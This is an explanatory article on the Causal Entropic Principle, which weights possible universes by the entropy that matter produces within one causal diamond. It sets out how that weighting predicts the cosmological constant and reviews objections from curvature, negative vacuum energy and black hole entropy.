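# The Causal Entropic Principle: weighting possible universes by the entropy they produce

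## The cosmological constant and why possible universes are weighted

The Causal Entropic Principle is a proposal in cosmology about what observers should expect to measure if the constants of physics vary across the universe. It weights each possible universe by the entropy that ordinary matter produces inside one causally connected region, using that entropy as a proxy for the number of observations made there. Bousso, Harnik and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, used it to explain why the energy of empty space is extremely small but not zero.

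### The cosmological constant problem

Einstein's equation for gravity allows a constant term, the cosmological constant, which behaves as an energy of empty space. The density of this energy stays constant as space expands and matter thins out. If it is positive, its gravity repels, so the expansion of the universe speeds up once matter is dilute enough. Astronomers discovered such an acceleration in 1998 from the dimness of distant supernovae. The density that fits the data is ρ_Λ = (1.25 ± 0.25) × 10^-123 in Planck units, which set the speed of light, Newton's constant and the reduced Planck constant to one. This is roughly 7 × 10^-30 grams per cubic centimetre.

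Nothing in particle physics suggests so small a number. In quantum field theory, every field has some energy even in its lowest state, and this contributes to the energy of empty space. Bousso estimates these contributions in *Precision cosmology and the landscape* (2006). The electron field alone should contribute about 10^-68 from energies up to about 100 GeV, the range in which physicists understand the electron well. Even this cautious estimate is 55 orders of magnitude too large. Extending the sum to 1 TeV gives 10^-64, and extending it to the Planck scale, where quantum gravity becomes important, gives a number of order one. The contributions have different signs, so they could in principle cancel, but they have no known connection with one another and would have to cancel to about the 122nd decimal place.

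Most particle physicists used to expect that some undiscovered symmetry forced the total to be exactly zero. Nobody found the symmetry, and then the supernova data pointed to a nonzero total.

### What an environmental explanation needs

Alternatively, the vacuum energy may vary between regions much larger than the visible universe, with observers existing only where it is small. This explanation aims to show that the observed value is not atypical among those that observers measure, though it does not make the value inevitable or even typical of all possible values. Bousso and colleagues list three conditions for it to work.

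The underlying theory must contain a state of empty space with an energy as low as ours. Physicists call each state of empty space a vacuum, and each vacuum has its own particles and constants. If the energies of N vacua are scattered at random over a range of order one, their average spacing is about 1/N, so N must be much larger than 10^123. String theory appears to have enough vacua. It needs six extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to see, and the ways of curling them up differ in the fluxes that thread their loops. In *The Cosmological Constant Problem, Dark Energy, and the Landscape of String Theory*, Bousso (2012) makes a deliberately crude estimate that about 500 loops, each with zero to nine units of flux, give 10^500 combinations. About 10^377 of those vacua would have an energy no larger in magnitude than 10^-123. The full set of vacua is called the landscape.

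The universe must also be able to reach such a vacuum from an ordinary starting point. Vacua with positive energy are not perfectly stable. Now and then a bubble of a different vacuum appears by quantum tunnelling and grows at almost the speed of light. The old vacuum between the bubbles expands faster than it decays, so this process, called eternal inflation, never ends and produces every kind of bubble infinitely many times. In the string landscape, one decay can change the vacuum energy enormously, which releases enough energy to fill the new bubble with hot matter. Older models lowered the energy in tiny steps and failed because they led to an empty universe.

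Only about one vacuum in 10^123 has an energy as small as ours, so we still need to explain why anyone would find themselves in one of these rare bubbles. Part of the explanation is that a region with a vacuum energy of order one has such a small horizon that it can hold only a few bits of information, presumably too few for an observer. This makes the expected vacuum energy well below one, but nowhere near as small as 10^-123. To explain the rest, we have to assign probabilities.

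### The probability formula and the flat prior

Bousso and colleagues write the probability of observing a given ρ_Λ as a product:

dP/dρ_Λ ∝ w(ρ_Λ) × (dp/dN) × (dN/dρ_Λ)

The last factor, the density of vacua, is the number of vacua per unit of energy density. The middle factor is the prior probability per vacuum, which reflects how readily cosmic history produces that vacuum, regardless of whether it contains observers. The weight w adjusts for the number of observations the vacuum contains. Nearly all the disagreement about anthropic predictions of the cosmological constant is about w.

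Physicists usually assume that the other two factors are constant near zero, which makes the prior flat. Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant* (1999), call this Weinberg's conjecture, after the physicist Steven Weinberg. Observers could exist in only a tiny part of the full range of values, and a smooth function hardly changes over so small an interval, provided that zero is not a special point. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1998), compare this to the distribution of temperatures in the Antarctic ice, which has to vanish at absolute zero and at the melting point, but there is no reason to expect anything peculiar at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

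Vilenkin, in *Anthropic predictions* (2004), doubts that the argument applies to string theory. Two vacua with almost the same energy need not be close together in the landscape, and inflation could favour one over the other by an exponentially large factor. Bousso and colleagues reply in a footnote that a model without an effectively flat prior is unlikely to solve the problem anyway. They may be right, but that is a reason to hope that the landscape is flat near zero, not evidence that it is. Vilenkin's doubt applies equally to every choice of w.

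A flat prior strongly favours large values on a logarithmic scale. The interval from 10^-122 to 10^-121 is ten times as wide as the one from 10^-123 to 10^-122, so it holds ten times as many vacua. The probability per logarithmic interval, dP/d(log ρ_Λ), is therefore proportional to ρ_Λ × w(ρ_Λ), where w is the weight. *Anthropic Origin of the Neutrino Mass from Cooling Failure* (2015) remarks that this, so far, only restates the cosmological constant problem in the language of a landscape. The weight has to fall quickly enough with increasing ρ_Λ to offset the factor of ρ_Λ, and the predicted value depends on where that happens.

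### Weinberg's bound

In 1987 Weinberg in effect proposed a simple weight, with w equal to one for universes where galaxies can form and zero for those where they cannot. He took galaxies to be a precondition for observers. Galaxies grow from slight unevenness in the early universe, as denser patches pull in surrounding matter. This growth stops when vacuum energy comes to dominate, so if that happens before any galaxies have formed, none ever will.

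Weinberg estimated the cut-off from observed galaxies. Astronomers date distant objects by redshift, z, and the matter density at redshift z was (1+z)^3 times today's. The most distant galaxies known to Weinberg were at a redshift of about 4.5, when matter was some 170 times denser than now. A more careful treatment of how matter collapses raises the limit about threefold, which gave Weinberg a limit of 550 times the present matter density. For negative values, which make the universe collapse again, the limit is about minus one times the present matter density, since life needs time to appear.

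Then astronomers found dwarf galaxies at redshifts of around 10. This raised the upper bound on the ratio of vacuum energy to matter to about 5,000 by Bousso and colleagues' estimate, or 4,000 by Vilenkin's. The looser bound is a weaker explanation of the observed ratio, which is 2.3. With a flat prior and a weight of one for every value up to 5,000, the chance of a positive value that low is about one in 2,000.

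Weinberg had allowed for this in his 1987 paper, *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant*. He noted that galaxy counts might rule out values within one or two orders of magnitude of the limit, in which case anthropic considerations would not explain why the constant is so small. The measured value is more than two orders of magnitude below even the original limit.

### Counting observers per baryon

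A yes-or-no weight counts a universe with a handful of galaxies the same as one full of them. To fix this, Vilenkin distinguishes a bound, the range outside which nobody exists to measure anything, from a prediction, the range that typical observers will find. This prediction depends on assuming that we are typical. Vilenkin calls this assumption the principle of mediocrity, and it is close to what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption.

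Martel and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. Once a clump of matter has collapsed, its later history hardly depends on ρ_Λ, so the number of astronomers per unit of galactic mass should be the same in every universe. The weight is then the fraction of all matter that ends up in galaxies. They wrote before cosmic acceleration was discovered, and compared the result with the positive values that some astronomers already suspected. Those values were somewhat below the predicted median but overlapped the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004), Lee Smolin, a critic of anthropic reasoning, puts the probability of a value as low as the real one at 5% or 12%, depending on technical assumptions, which is much higher than one in 2,000.

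Bousso and colleagues object first to the way this weight handles infinity. Eternal inflation makes infinitely many bubbles of each kind, and each bubble is infinitely large inside, so any vacuum that allows observers has infinitely many of them. Comparing two infinities gives no definite answer until someone chooses an order of counting. Half of the whole numbers are even if one counts in the usual order, but listing two even numbers after every odd one makes the share two thirds. Cosmologists call such a counting rule a measure, and the problem of choosing one the measure problem. In *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008) accept that a flat prior with anthropic selection fits the data reasonably well, but point out that the predicted distribution depends on the measure.

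One such rule is to count observers per baryon (a proton or neutron). Martel and colleagues adopted it in a footnote that begins "We have not thought through the problems associated with infinite subuniverses". Bousso and colleagues see no reason why the efficiency of turning baryons into observers should matter if a vacuum contains infinitely many of both.

The rule also depends on a particular kind of particle. If two vacua have different numbers of photons per baryon, counting per baryon and counting per photon give different answers. A vacuum with quite different physics may contain nothing that could be called a baryon. This objection matters little when only ρ_Λ differs from its value in our universe, which is the case both sides calculated, but it becomes serious if the method is extended to the whole landscape.

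The remaining complaint, about the data, is that the prediction depends heavily on how large a galaxy has to be before observers can arise in it, which nobody knows. Small galaxies form early, when matter is dense, so they can form even with a larger cosmological constant. Bousso and colleagues, who proposed the rival weight, calculated the distribution for three minimum masses in the paper that argues for it.

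| Minimum galaxy mass (solar masses) | Reason for choosing it | Predicted median compared with the observed value | Observed value below the median by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | The smallest galaxies detected | Nearly 1,000 times larger | 3.5σ |
| 10^9 | Smaller galaxies may lose the heavy elements that supernovae make | More than 100 times larger | 2.9σ |
| 10^12 | Galaxies as large as the Milky Way | 22 times larger | 1.8σ |

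By convention, a result beyond 2σ falls outside the central 95% of a distribution. Only the last row's result is within 2σ, and Bousso and colleagues find no compelling argument for such a demanding requirement.

Three years earlier, Vilenkin had obtained nearly the same number for giant galaxies, a median about 20 times the observed value. He counted it as a success because the observed value lies within the 95% range. The two sides therefore largely agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether using the bottom row of the table is justified.

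Pogosian and Vilenkin, in *Anthropic predictions for vacuum energy and neutrino masses* (2006), argue that small galaxies are less hospitable to life. Dwarf galaxies are poor in the heavy elements that planets need, and they turn less of their gas into stars. They are also denser, so planets are exposed to more nearby supernovae and more passing stars that can send comets towards them. Pogosian and Vilenkin measure agreement by typicality, the combined probability of all values less likely than the observed one. With third-year data from the WMAP satellite, typicality is 22% if observers need a galaxy of at least 10^12 solar masses, 11% for a minimum of 10^11 and 7% for 10^10, so agreement weakens gradually as the minimum falls. These figures depend on a fairly low estimate of how clumpy matter is today. First-year WMAP data gave about 10% for the largest minimum mass, and Pogosian and Vilenkin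 acknowledge that combining WMAP with other surveys can raise the clumpiness estimate again. They also did not calculate typicality for minimum masses of 10^9 or 10^7, where Bousso and colleagues find the serious conflict.

Vilenkin turns the assumption into a prediction that, if anthropic selection explains the cosmological constant, intelligent life must need conditions found mainly in giant galaxies. Future work on habitable planets could in principle test this. Until then, the minimum mass is an adjustable number, and the most concrete argument for it, based on heavy elements, supports only about 10^9.

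Another difficulty arises if the initial unevenness of the universe can also vary. Greater unevenness makes galaxies form sooner, so the tolerable ρ_Λ rises as the cube of the unevenness. Smolin concludes that both quantities are about two orders of magnitude below their most likely values. Pogosian and Vilenkin answer that the probability separates into two factors, one for the unevenness and one for the ratio of ρ_Λ to the cube of the unevenness, and that the observed ratio still has a typicality of 22%. This is correct, but it only supports a prediction about the ratio, and any prediction of ρ_Λ itself still depends on an unknown prior.

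Bousso and colleagues attribute these failures to counting per baryon, not to any vagueness about what observers require. They keep the formula and the flat prior, but count within a single causal diamond, the largest region across which matter can interact, rather than within a fixed quantity of matter.

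## The principle and the value it predicts

The Causal Entropic Principle combines two conjectures:

1. The universe consists of one causal diamond. Nobody can probe a larger region, so a larger region should not count as part of spacetime.
2. The number of observations is proportional to ΔS, the total entropy that ordinary matter produces inside the diamond.

Bousso proposed both in *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation* in May 2006 and expanded on them that October in *Precision cosmology and the landscape*. Harnik, Kribs and Perez had independently come to a similar view of why a small cosmological constant is favoured, and the four physicists published the full calculation together in 2007.

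### Why only one causal diamond

The restriction to one diamond comes from a puzzle about black holes. A black hole slowly evaporates by giving off Hawking radiation, and there is now considerable evidence that this process preserves information. If it does, the radiation must carry the complete quantum state of whatever fell in. But the matter that fell in is also still inside, so the same state would exist twice at once, and quantum mechanics does not allow a state to be copied. Bousso (2007) calls this the xeroxing paradox in the conference talk *Cosmological Predictions in the Landscape*.

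No observer can see both copies, because one is inside the horizon and the other outside. The contradiction disappears if physicists describe only what a single observer could measure, instead of the whole spacetime at once. This idea is called black hole complementarity. Bousso argues that cosmology needs the same restriction, since horizons hide most of an eternally inflating universe from any one observer. Someone outside a black hole can at least calculate the interior from the initial conditions, but in eternal inflation bubbles form at random, so nobody could work out the global layout even in principle.

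This is an extrapolation, because the global description leads to a contradiction for black holes but to infinities in eternal inflation. Different measures resolve those infinities differently, and some other measure might turn out to be right. The practical benefit is clearer. A diamond is finite, so it contains a definite number of observers per vacuum, and there is no need to choose an order of counting. Bousso and colleagues say that a reader may accept the proposal on these pragmatic grounds alone. Phillips and Albrecht (2009) take the restriction as an input in *Effects of Inhomogeneity on the Causal Entropic prediction of Lambda*, without arguing for or against it.

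### Why entropy stands in for observers

Observers, whatever they consist of, have to store and process information. This takes free energy, energy that can still do work, and none is left once everything has reached the same temperature. Dividing the free energy by the temperature at which it is finally radiated away gives the increase in entropy, ΔS, which roughly equals the number of particles emitted. Bousso assumes that every elementary operation raises the entropy by at least about one unit, so ΔS limits how many operations can take place. The weight is linear in ΔS because two observers produce twice as much entropy as one. There may be a minimum ΔS below which no observers exist, but this threshold would hardly affect the prediction for ρ_Λ.

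Thermodynamics provides only the upper limit on observations. Nearly all the entropy in our universe comes from processes that involve no observers, so the claim that observations are proportional to ΔS is a further assumption about averages. Bousso's *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) describes ΔS as an upper bound on the complexity of a region that might, on average, be proportional to the number of observers. *The Entropic Landscape* (Bousso and Harnik, 2010) points out that galaxies are also necessary but not sufficient for observers like us, yet cosmologists use them as a proxy for observers. Entropy has the advantage of being defined in every vacuum where ordinary notions of space and time apply, including those with no galaxies or baryons.

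The predicted value of the cosmological constant depends little on the assumption that entropy production tracks the number of observers. Bousso and colleagues note that they could have kept the causal diamond and estimated the number of observers in a more traditional way, with nearly the same result.

### The boundaries of the diamond

The diamond has two boundaries, both made of light rays. The lower boundary spreads outwards from a point on a worldline (a path through spacetime, such as an observer's) at reheating, when early inflation ended and filled space with hot matter. Matter can begin to form complex structures only after reheating, and no faster than light can travel. The upper boundary closes in on the far future of the worldline. If the cosmological constant is positive, this boundary is the cosmological horizon, and nothing beyond it can affect the worldline.

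ΔS is the entropy that leaves through the diamond's upper boundary minus the entropy that enters through its lower one. This excludes the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe. This radiation carries more entropy than all starlight, but nearly all of it entered from outside because the diamond was still small when the radiation formed.

The principle also leaves out the entropy of horizons, which would otherwise dominate the total. By Phillips and Albrecht's figures, a single black hole of ten million solar masses has an entropy of 10^91, the cosmological horizon has about 10^122, and all the stars in our diamond produce only about 10^86. Bousso and colleagues exclude horizon entropy because they see no connection between the growth of a horizon and observation. They doubt that counting the entropy of newly formed black holes would change the prediction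 much, since the largest black holes grew fastest a few billion years after the big bang, around when stars produced most of their entropy. Black holes eventually release entropy as they evaporate, but they argue that a typical diamond is empty by then.

### How the diamond depends on the cosmological constant

The size of the diamond depends on a single timescale:

t_Λ = √(3 / (8πρ_Λ))

In our universe t_Λ is 16.7 billion years. Vacuum energy overtakes matter at 0.59 t_Λ, or 9.8 billion years after the big bang, and the expansion then gets steadily closer to exponential.

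ΔS depends on the comoving volume V_c inside the diamond, which determines how much matter the diamond contains. At first V_c grows in proportion to time, as light from the starting point reaches more matter. Vacuum energy has no noticeable effect early on, so this growth doesn't depend on ρ_Λ. The diamond is widest when its two boundaries meet, at 0.23 t_Λ, or 3.9 billion years in our universe. V_c then shrinks, and eventually it falls exponentially as the accelerating expansion carries matter across the horizon.

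The diamond's greatest comoving volume and the length of time it stays large are both proportional to t_Λ. The comoving four-volume is the volume added up over all times, so it is proportional to t_Λ², and so to 1/ρ_Λ. A vacuum with a tenth of our cosmological constant has a diamond with ten times the four-volume.

### Where the entropy comes from

The causal diamond is large enough to matter only between about 100 million and 100 billion years after the big bang. Bousso and colleagues found that starlight warming dust produces the most entropy in that period.

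In the paper's estimate, about a tenth of all baryons end up in stars, and stars burn about a tenth of those. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 7 MeV per baryon. Stars emit this energy mostly as visible light, but interstellar dust absorbs more than half of it and re-emits it as infrared photons of about 20 meV. Each visible photon becomes more than 100 infrared ones. Dividing 7 MeV by 20 meV gives 3.5 × 10^8 photons per burned baryon. Only one baryon in a hundred burns, so the average over all baryons is of order 10^6 photons.

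The competing processes release less energy, and at no lower a temperature:

| Source | Energy released, as a fraction of the mass in stars | Entropy compared with starlight on dust |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight absorbed by dust | 7 × 10^-4 | 1 |
| Matter falling into giant black holes in active galaxies | 10^-4 | At most about a sixth |
| Supernovae from collapsing stars, light only | 10^-5 | Less than a tenth |
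| Gas cooling as galaxies form | 10^-6 | Less than a hundredth |

Collapsing stars release far more energy than the table suggests, but 99% of it leaves as neutrinos. Each neutrino carries so much energy that there are relatively few of them, so they carry little entropy. Active galaxies come closest to starlight, but even at their brightest they gave off only a third as much light as stars do today, which is itself about a tenth of what stars gave off at their peak.

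### Adding up the entropy

The weight of a vacuum is the entropy production rate per unit of comoving volume, multiplied by the volume inside the diamond and summed over time:

ΔS(ρ_Λ) = ∫ V_c(ρ_Λ, t) × (d²S / dV_c dt) dt

To find the rate of entropy production, Bousso and colleagues started from two histories of star formation reconstructed from observations, one by Nagamine and colleagues and one by Hopkins and Beacom. For each generation of stars, they worked out how much light stars of different masses give off and how long they last. A star twice as heavy as the Sun is about eleven times as bright but lasts just over a sixth as long. Star formation peaks at 1.7 billion years in one history and 2.8 billion in the other. Entropy production peaks slightly later, at 2.3 and 3.3 billion years, because stars keep shining after they form.

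The rate could also depend on ρ_Λ, since a large cosmological constant stops galaxies from forming. Bousso and colleagues allowed for this by scaling star formation with the fraction of matter in clumps above 10^7 solar masses, the minimum mass at which gas cools quickly enough to make stars. The choice of minimum mass strongly affects the count per baryon, but it hardly affects the answer here, because values of ρ_Λ large enough to disrupt galaxies already have little weight.

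### Why the distribution has a peak

Suppose matter produced entropy at a constant rate. ΔS would then be proportional to the causal diamond's four-volume, and so to 1/ρ_Λ. The probability per logarithmic interval is ρ_Λ × ΔS, so the two factors would cancel, leaving a distribution flat in log ρ_Λ. A value near 10^-121 would be no more likely than one near 10^-123. Counting only the entropy produced within the diamond therefore removes the strong preference for large values that a flat prior creates, but it does not favor any particular value.

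The preferred value comes from the rise and fall of the actual rate of entropy production. In a universe with 100 times our cosmological constant, the causal diamond is widest after only 0.4 billion years, before most stars have formed. By 2.3 billion years, it holds about 1/250 as much matter as ours did at that age. This reduction more than offsets the hundredfold larger number of vacua.

In a universe with a hundredth of our cosmological constant, the diamond is widest at about 38 billion years. It is then ten times as large as ours ever gets, but most of the starlight has been produced by that time. At 2.3 billion years it holds no more matter than our diamond did, because the lower light cone limits the volume and is the same in both universes. Phillips and Albrecht likewise find that larger diamonds contain little more stellar entropy. The smallest stars burn for about 5,000 billion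 years, so ΔS keeps rising slowly as ρ_Λ falls, but it levels off once the diamond stays wide for longer than those stars last. Below that point, the probability depends only on the prior, which makes a value ten times less likely for each tenfold drop in ρ_Λ.

The most probable universe is therefore one whose diamond is widest when entropy production peaks. Setting 0.23 t_Λ equal to t_peak and solving for the density gives

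ρ_Λ ≈ 0.006 / t_peak²

in Planck units. Peaks at 2.3 and 3.3 billion years give 3.3 × 10^-123 and 1.6 × 10^-123, compared with an observed value of 1.25 × 10^-123.

### The prediction

The full calculation gives similar numbers:

| Star formation history | Entropy production peaks at | Median ρ_Λ | 1σ range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagamine and colleagues | 2.3 billion years | 5.6 × 10^-123 | 4.2 × 10^-124 to 5.8 × 10^-122 |
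| Hopkins and Beacom | 3.3 billion years | 2.1 × 10^-123 | 2.4 × 10^-124 to 1.4 × 10^-122 |

The medians are about 4.5 and 1.7 times the observed value, which lies well inside both ranges. The older approach of counting observers per baryon gave medians between 22 and nearly 1,000 times too large. The new medians are closer because the preferred value depends on when stars produce most of their entropy. In the older approach it depends on when galaxies first form, which is considerably earlier.

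Other physicists have repeated the calculation. *Predictions of the causal entropic principle for environmental conditions of the universe* (2007) used three star formation histories and found that the differences between them made the result somewhat uncertain. Phillips and Albrecht, also using several histories, put the 1σ range at roughly 10^-124 to 10^-122.

All these figures assume that only ρ_Λ varies. Bousso and colleagues kept the other constants and the initial unevenness of matter at their observed values, and considered only positive values of ρ_Λ in a universe without spatial curvature. They also took the timing of star formation from observation. They therefore predict a relation between ρ_Λ and the time at which stars shine most, but do not explain that time.

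The paper claims only that the observed value was "not unlikely". There is one cosmological constant to measure, and a single measurement can't show more than that, so it makes no difference whether the value falls half a standard deviation above or below the median. This test is fairly easy to pass, since each 1σ range covers about a factor of 100. The older approach predicts a narrower 1σ range, and the observed value lies outside it even if only the largest galaxies can host observers.

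### Why now?

The cosmological constant poses a second puzzle. The ratio of vacuum energy to matter changes enormously over cosmic history, yet we live at a time when it is only 2.3. Cosmologists call this the coincidence problem, or the "why now" problem.

Bousso and Harnik show that the causal diamond explains the coincidence for observers of any kind. Suppose they live at time t_obs. If vacuum energy becomes important only long after t_obs, it cannot affect their number, and larger values are more probable under the prior. If it becomes important long before t_obs, the expansion has already emptied the diamond, and the number of observers falls exponentially. Vacuum energy therefore most likely begins to dominate at around t_obs, which makes ρ_Λ roughly proportional to 1/t_obs².

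This argument needs only the causal diamond and a flat prior, with no assumptions about entropy, galaxies or carbon. Bousso's *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* therefore describe the coincidence as the main problem that the diamond solves. The entropy conjecture adds a way to estimate t_obs without defining an observer.

### A universe without heavy elements

It is easiest to judge whether entropy is a good stand-in for observers by considering universes similar to ours. Bousso and colleagues imagine one without heavy elements. Galaxies still form and stars still burn, but there is no dust to turn each visible photon into many infrared ones, so ΔS is about 100 times smaller, and so is the weight. Anthropic arguments often require heavy elements explicitly, because planets and complex chemistry depend on them. The Causal Entropic Principle favors universes with heavy elements because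 their dust increases the number of photons. Bousso and Harnik add that ΔS would be smaller still without stars, and even smaller without galaxies.

The principle can also be used to estimate where and when observers in our own universe should live. Most of the entropy comes from dust near stars, so the estimate is inside galaxies, when the universe is around ten billion years old, and both parts are correct.

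These examples show that ΔS tends to be high where life like ours is possible, but they are weaker evidence that ΔS is proportional to the number of observers. The factor of 100 comes only from the dust being cold, whereas life needs heavy elements for their chemistry. If life is impossible without heavy elements, a universe without them should have a weight of zero rather than one hundredth.

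## Tests and objections from physics

The 2007 calculation varied only ρ_Λ and kept everything else as it is in our universe. Bousso and colleagues defend this as a consistency check, arguing that if the observed value were improbable even among universes that otherwise match ours, it would be even less probable across the whole landscape. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because the prediction could still fail once other parameters vary too.

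### Unevenness and matter content

The most obvious threat is Q, the initial unevenness of matter, which is about 2 × 10^-5 in our universe. A larger Q makes galaxies form earlier, so they can form despite a larger ρ_Λ. Mersini-Houghton and Adams (2008) calculate in *Limitations of anthropic predictions for the cosmological constant Λ* that if galaxies could form by a redshift of 100, Weinberg's bound would rise from 550 to about 5 million times the present matter density.

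In *Predictions of the causal entropic principle for environmental conditions of the universe*, James Cline, Andrew Frey and Gilbert Holder tested whether the Causal Entropic Principle has the same problem. The original calculation had kept the shape of the observed star formation history and changed only its height. They instead used a model by Hernquist and Springel, which multiplies two factors. One is the fraction of matter in clumps where gas reaches about 10,000 K, hot enough to radiate its heat away and collapse into stars. The other is the efficiency of that cooling, which depends on how fast the universe is expanding. Both factors follow from the cosmological parameters, so the model gives a separate star formation history for each universe.

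Raising Q to 10,000 times its observed value moved the most probable ρ_Λ by only about a factor of ten. If galaxy formation set the limit, ρ_Λ could have risen by a factor of 10^12. The shift is smaller because stars typically shine for about a billion years, whether they form after one million years or a hundred million, so entropy production still peaks at a similar time. At very low Q, galaxy formation should become the limiting factor again.

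Cline and colleagues then held ρ_Λ at its observed value and calculated the weight for three other quantities:

| Quantity | Weight at the observed value, compared with the maximum | Why a larger value produces more entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial unevenness, Q | About 1/8 | Stars form earlier |
| Amount of matter relative to photons | About 1/8 | Matter clumps more readily |
| Baryons as a share of all matter | About 1/2 | More gas is available for stars, until its pressure resists collapse |

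These figures leave out the priors. The entropy weight changes by less than a factor of ten over a very wide range of Q, so the probability of a given Q depends almost entirely on its prior. Cline and colleagues consider priors proportional to Q^n, with n between -1 and 1. If n is -1, every tenfold interval of Q is equally likely under the prior, and our value is unremarkable. If n is 0, each tenfold interval is ten times as likely as the one below it, and the entropy weight does not offset this preference for larger values. An excess of black holes might offset it, but the calculation does not include this effect. The prediction of ρ_Λ therefore holds up when Q varies, but the principle does not by itself explain the value of Q.

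### Curvature

The original calculation also assumed that space is flat. *Curvature Constraints from the Causal Entropic Principle* (Bozek, Albrecht and Phillips, 2009) varies both curvature and ρ_Λ, using the same star formation model and a uniform prior on each. It expresses curvature as an energy density and compares it with today's matter density.

In open universes, which have negative curvature, the most probable combination is a ρ_Λ of 7.9 × 10^-123 and a curvature 4.3 times the matter density. Observations at the time limited negative curvature in our universe to 0.016 times the matter density, at least 270 times less than the most probable value. Our universe is therefore outside the region that contains 95% of the probability, but inside the one that contains 99.7%.

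The fit is worse for closed universes, which have positive curvature, and our universe falls only within the 99.99% region. In these universes, curvature and vacuum energy can nearly balance, so that the universe "loiters", hardly expanding while structure keeps growing. This gives a large causal diamond and many stars, which favours values of curvature and vacuum energy far above ours. Bozek and colleagues have little confidence in the star formation model at the far end of this range.

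If both signs of curvature are possible, our universe lies within the 95% region. Some of this improvement over the distribution for open universes alone may come from the choice of variable, because the boundaries of such regions depend on it. The combined distribution was plotted against curvature itself, but the open one was plotted against the logarithm of curvature.

The prior on curvature matters more, because a flat prior favours strongly curved universes, just as a flat prior on ρ_Λ favours large cosmological constants. But if early inflation flattened space, the prior should depend on how long inflation lasted. In *A Geometric Solution to the Coincidence Problem*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2011) assume a prior that falls only slowly with the logarithm of the time at which curvature comes to dominate the expansion, so curvature too small to detect is not surprising. The prediction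 of ρ_Λ is less sensitive to the curvature prior, since Bozek and colleagues find roughly the same distribution at a fixed negative curvature as in flat space.

### Negative cosmological constants

About half the vacua in the landscape should have negative energy, and the 2007 calculation left them out. Bousso and colleagues reported only a preliminary analysis, in which negative values were somewhat favoured but not by enough to make our positive value unlikely.

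Salem did the calculation for both signs of ρ_Λ in *Negative vacuum energy densities and the causal diamond measure* (2009) and reached a worse result. He counted galaxies instead of entropy, and only those with the same mass, density and age as the Milky Way. He excluded any that reached this age after the expansion had ended, to avoid counting galaxies in a collapsing universe. Even so, 99.6% of observers would measure a smaller ρ_Λ than ours, and most would find it negative. This is because the diamond's geometry lets it hold much more matter when ρ_Λ is negative than when it is positive with the same magnitude.

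Salem's main figure uses a diamond without the lower boundary at reheating. Including that boundary, as the Causal Entropic Principle does, gives a share of 98%, which puts our value just outside the central 95%. The result hardly depends on the details of the galaxies. Varying the time between a galaxy's formation and its observers from zero to ten billion years keeps the main figure between 98.7% and 99.7%. Galaxies collide more often in universes with a smaller constant, and if collisions prevent life, the calculation overcounts observers there. Salem doubts that this effect is large enough to help much.

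This objection concerns the diamond, so a better proxy for observers would not obviously answer it. Bousso accepts the limitation. In *New Scale Factor Measure* (2012), Bousso writes that the closely related causal patch succeeds "at least over positive values", and a review by Bousso from the same year adds that no measure is fully satisfactory for vacua with zero or negative energy.

### Many diamonds in one universe

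The original calculation treats matter as perfectly smooth, so every worldline that moves with the expansion has the same diamond. Phillips and Albrecht point out that this is no longer true once matter clumps. In the far future, the cosmological horizon around a worldline encloses either a single bound clump of matter or almost nothing, depending on where the worldline runs. One universe therefore has many different diamonds, and its weight has to be an average over them.

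This reopens the question of evaporating black holes. A late causal diamond centred on a clump of matter is not empty, though a typical one may be, as Bousso and colleagues argued. A black hole of ten million solar masses evaporates after about 10^86 years, producing 10^91 units of entropy, far more than the 10^86 from stars. Stars could not make up the difference later, because burning every baryon in a clump of 10^15 solar masses would add only about 10^79.

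Whether this entropy counts depends on which worldlines one averages over:

| Choice of worldlines | Where they end up | Prediction for ρ_Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced in the late universe | Nearly all in empty space | Survives |
| Spread evenly through the early universe, then following real matter | Ejected from their galaxy or inside a black hole | Probably survives |
| Spread evenly through the early universe, then following ideal particles of negligible mass | Possibly in orbit around a black hole until it evaporates | Loses its peak if such orbits are common |

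The second and third choices differ only in the very far future. Close encounters throw most stars out of a galaxy within about 10^20 years. The remaining matter loses energy to gravitational waves and falls into the central black hole after about 10^24 years, so hardly any real matter is still nearby when the hole evaporates. An ideal particle loses no energy to gravitational waves, so it could stay in orbit.

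The peak disappears because a black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, which is assumed to be proportional to the mass of the clump around it. Clumps are larger where ρ_Λ is smaller, and for small ρ_Λ the average of their squared mass is proportional to 1/ρ_Λ. This exactly cancels the flat prior's weighting toward large values, so the distribution is flat in log ρ_Λ down to arbitrarily small values. Large values remain improbable, but the distribution no longer singles out our value.

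Phillips and Albrecht see no better reason for the first choice than for the other two. One could add it to the principle as an extra rule, but choosing a rule to save the prediction would make the prediction less impressive, and counting observers per baryon needs no such rule.

### Larger sources of entropy

Starlight on dust is the main source of entropy only because the principle excludes several larger ones. In *Replacing Anthropy with entropy*, Maor, Kephart and colleagues (2008) argue that the prediction works because of these exclusions. They estimate that matter falling into giant black holes adds about 10^90 units of horizon entropy a year in the observable universe, compared with a few times 10^75 from starlight on dust.

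Excluding horizons only partly solves this problem. When two giant black holes merge, about a tenth of their mass can escape as gravitational waves. Maor and colleagues estimate that these waves add another 10^90 units of entropy a year, averaged over cosmic history. The waves are outside any horizon, so the principle has to exclude them separately, perhaps by counting them as gravity rather than matter.

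Including black holes might not change the predicted ρ_Λ much, but it weakens the claim that entropy tracks observers. The black hole at the center of the Milky Way has a few million solar masses, whereas the largest black holes have more than a billion. If observers were distributed in proportion to the entropy from mergers, the odds of living in a galaxy with such a small central black hole would be about one in a million.

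Reheating also produced far more entropy than stars. Maor and colleagues show that if the diamond were widest at reheating, the preferred ρ_Λ would be exponentially close to zero. The principle avoids this by starting the diamond at reheating, a boundary that Salem calls ad hoc. The argument from black holes was that physics should describe only what one observer can measure, but when we observe the cosmic microwave background, we receive light from outside this smaller diamond.

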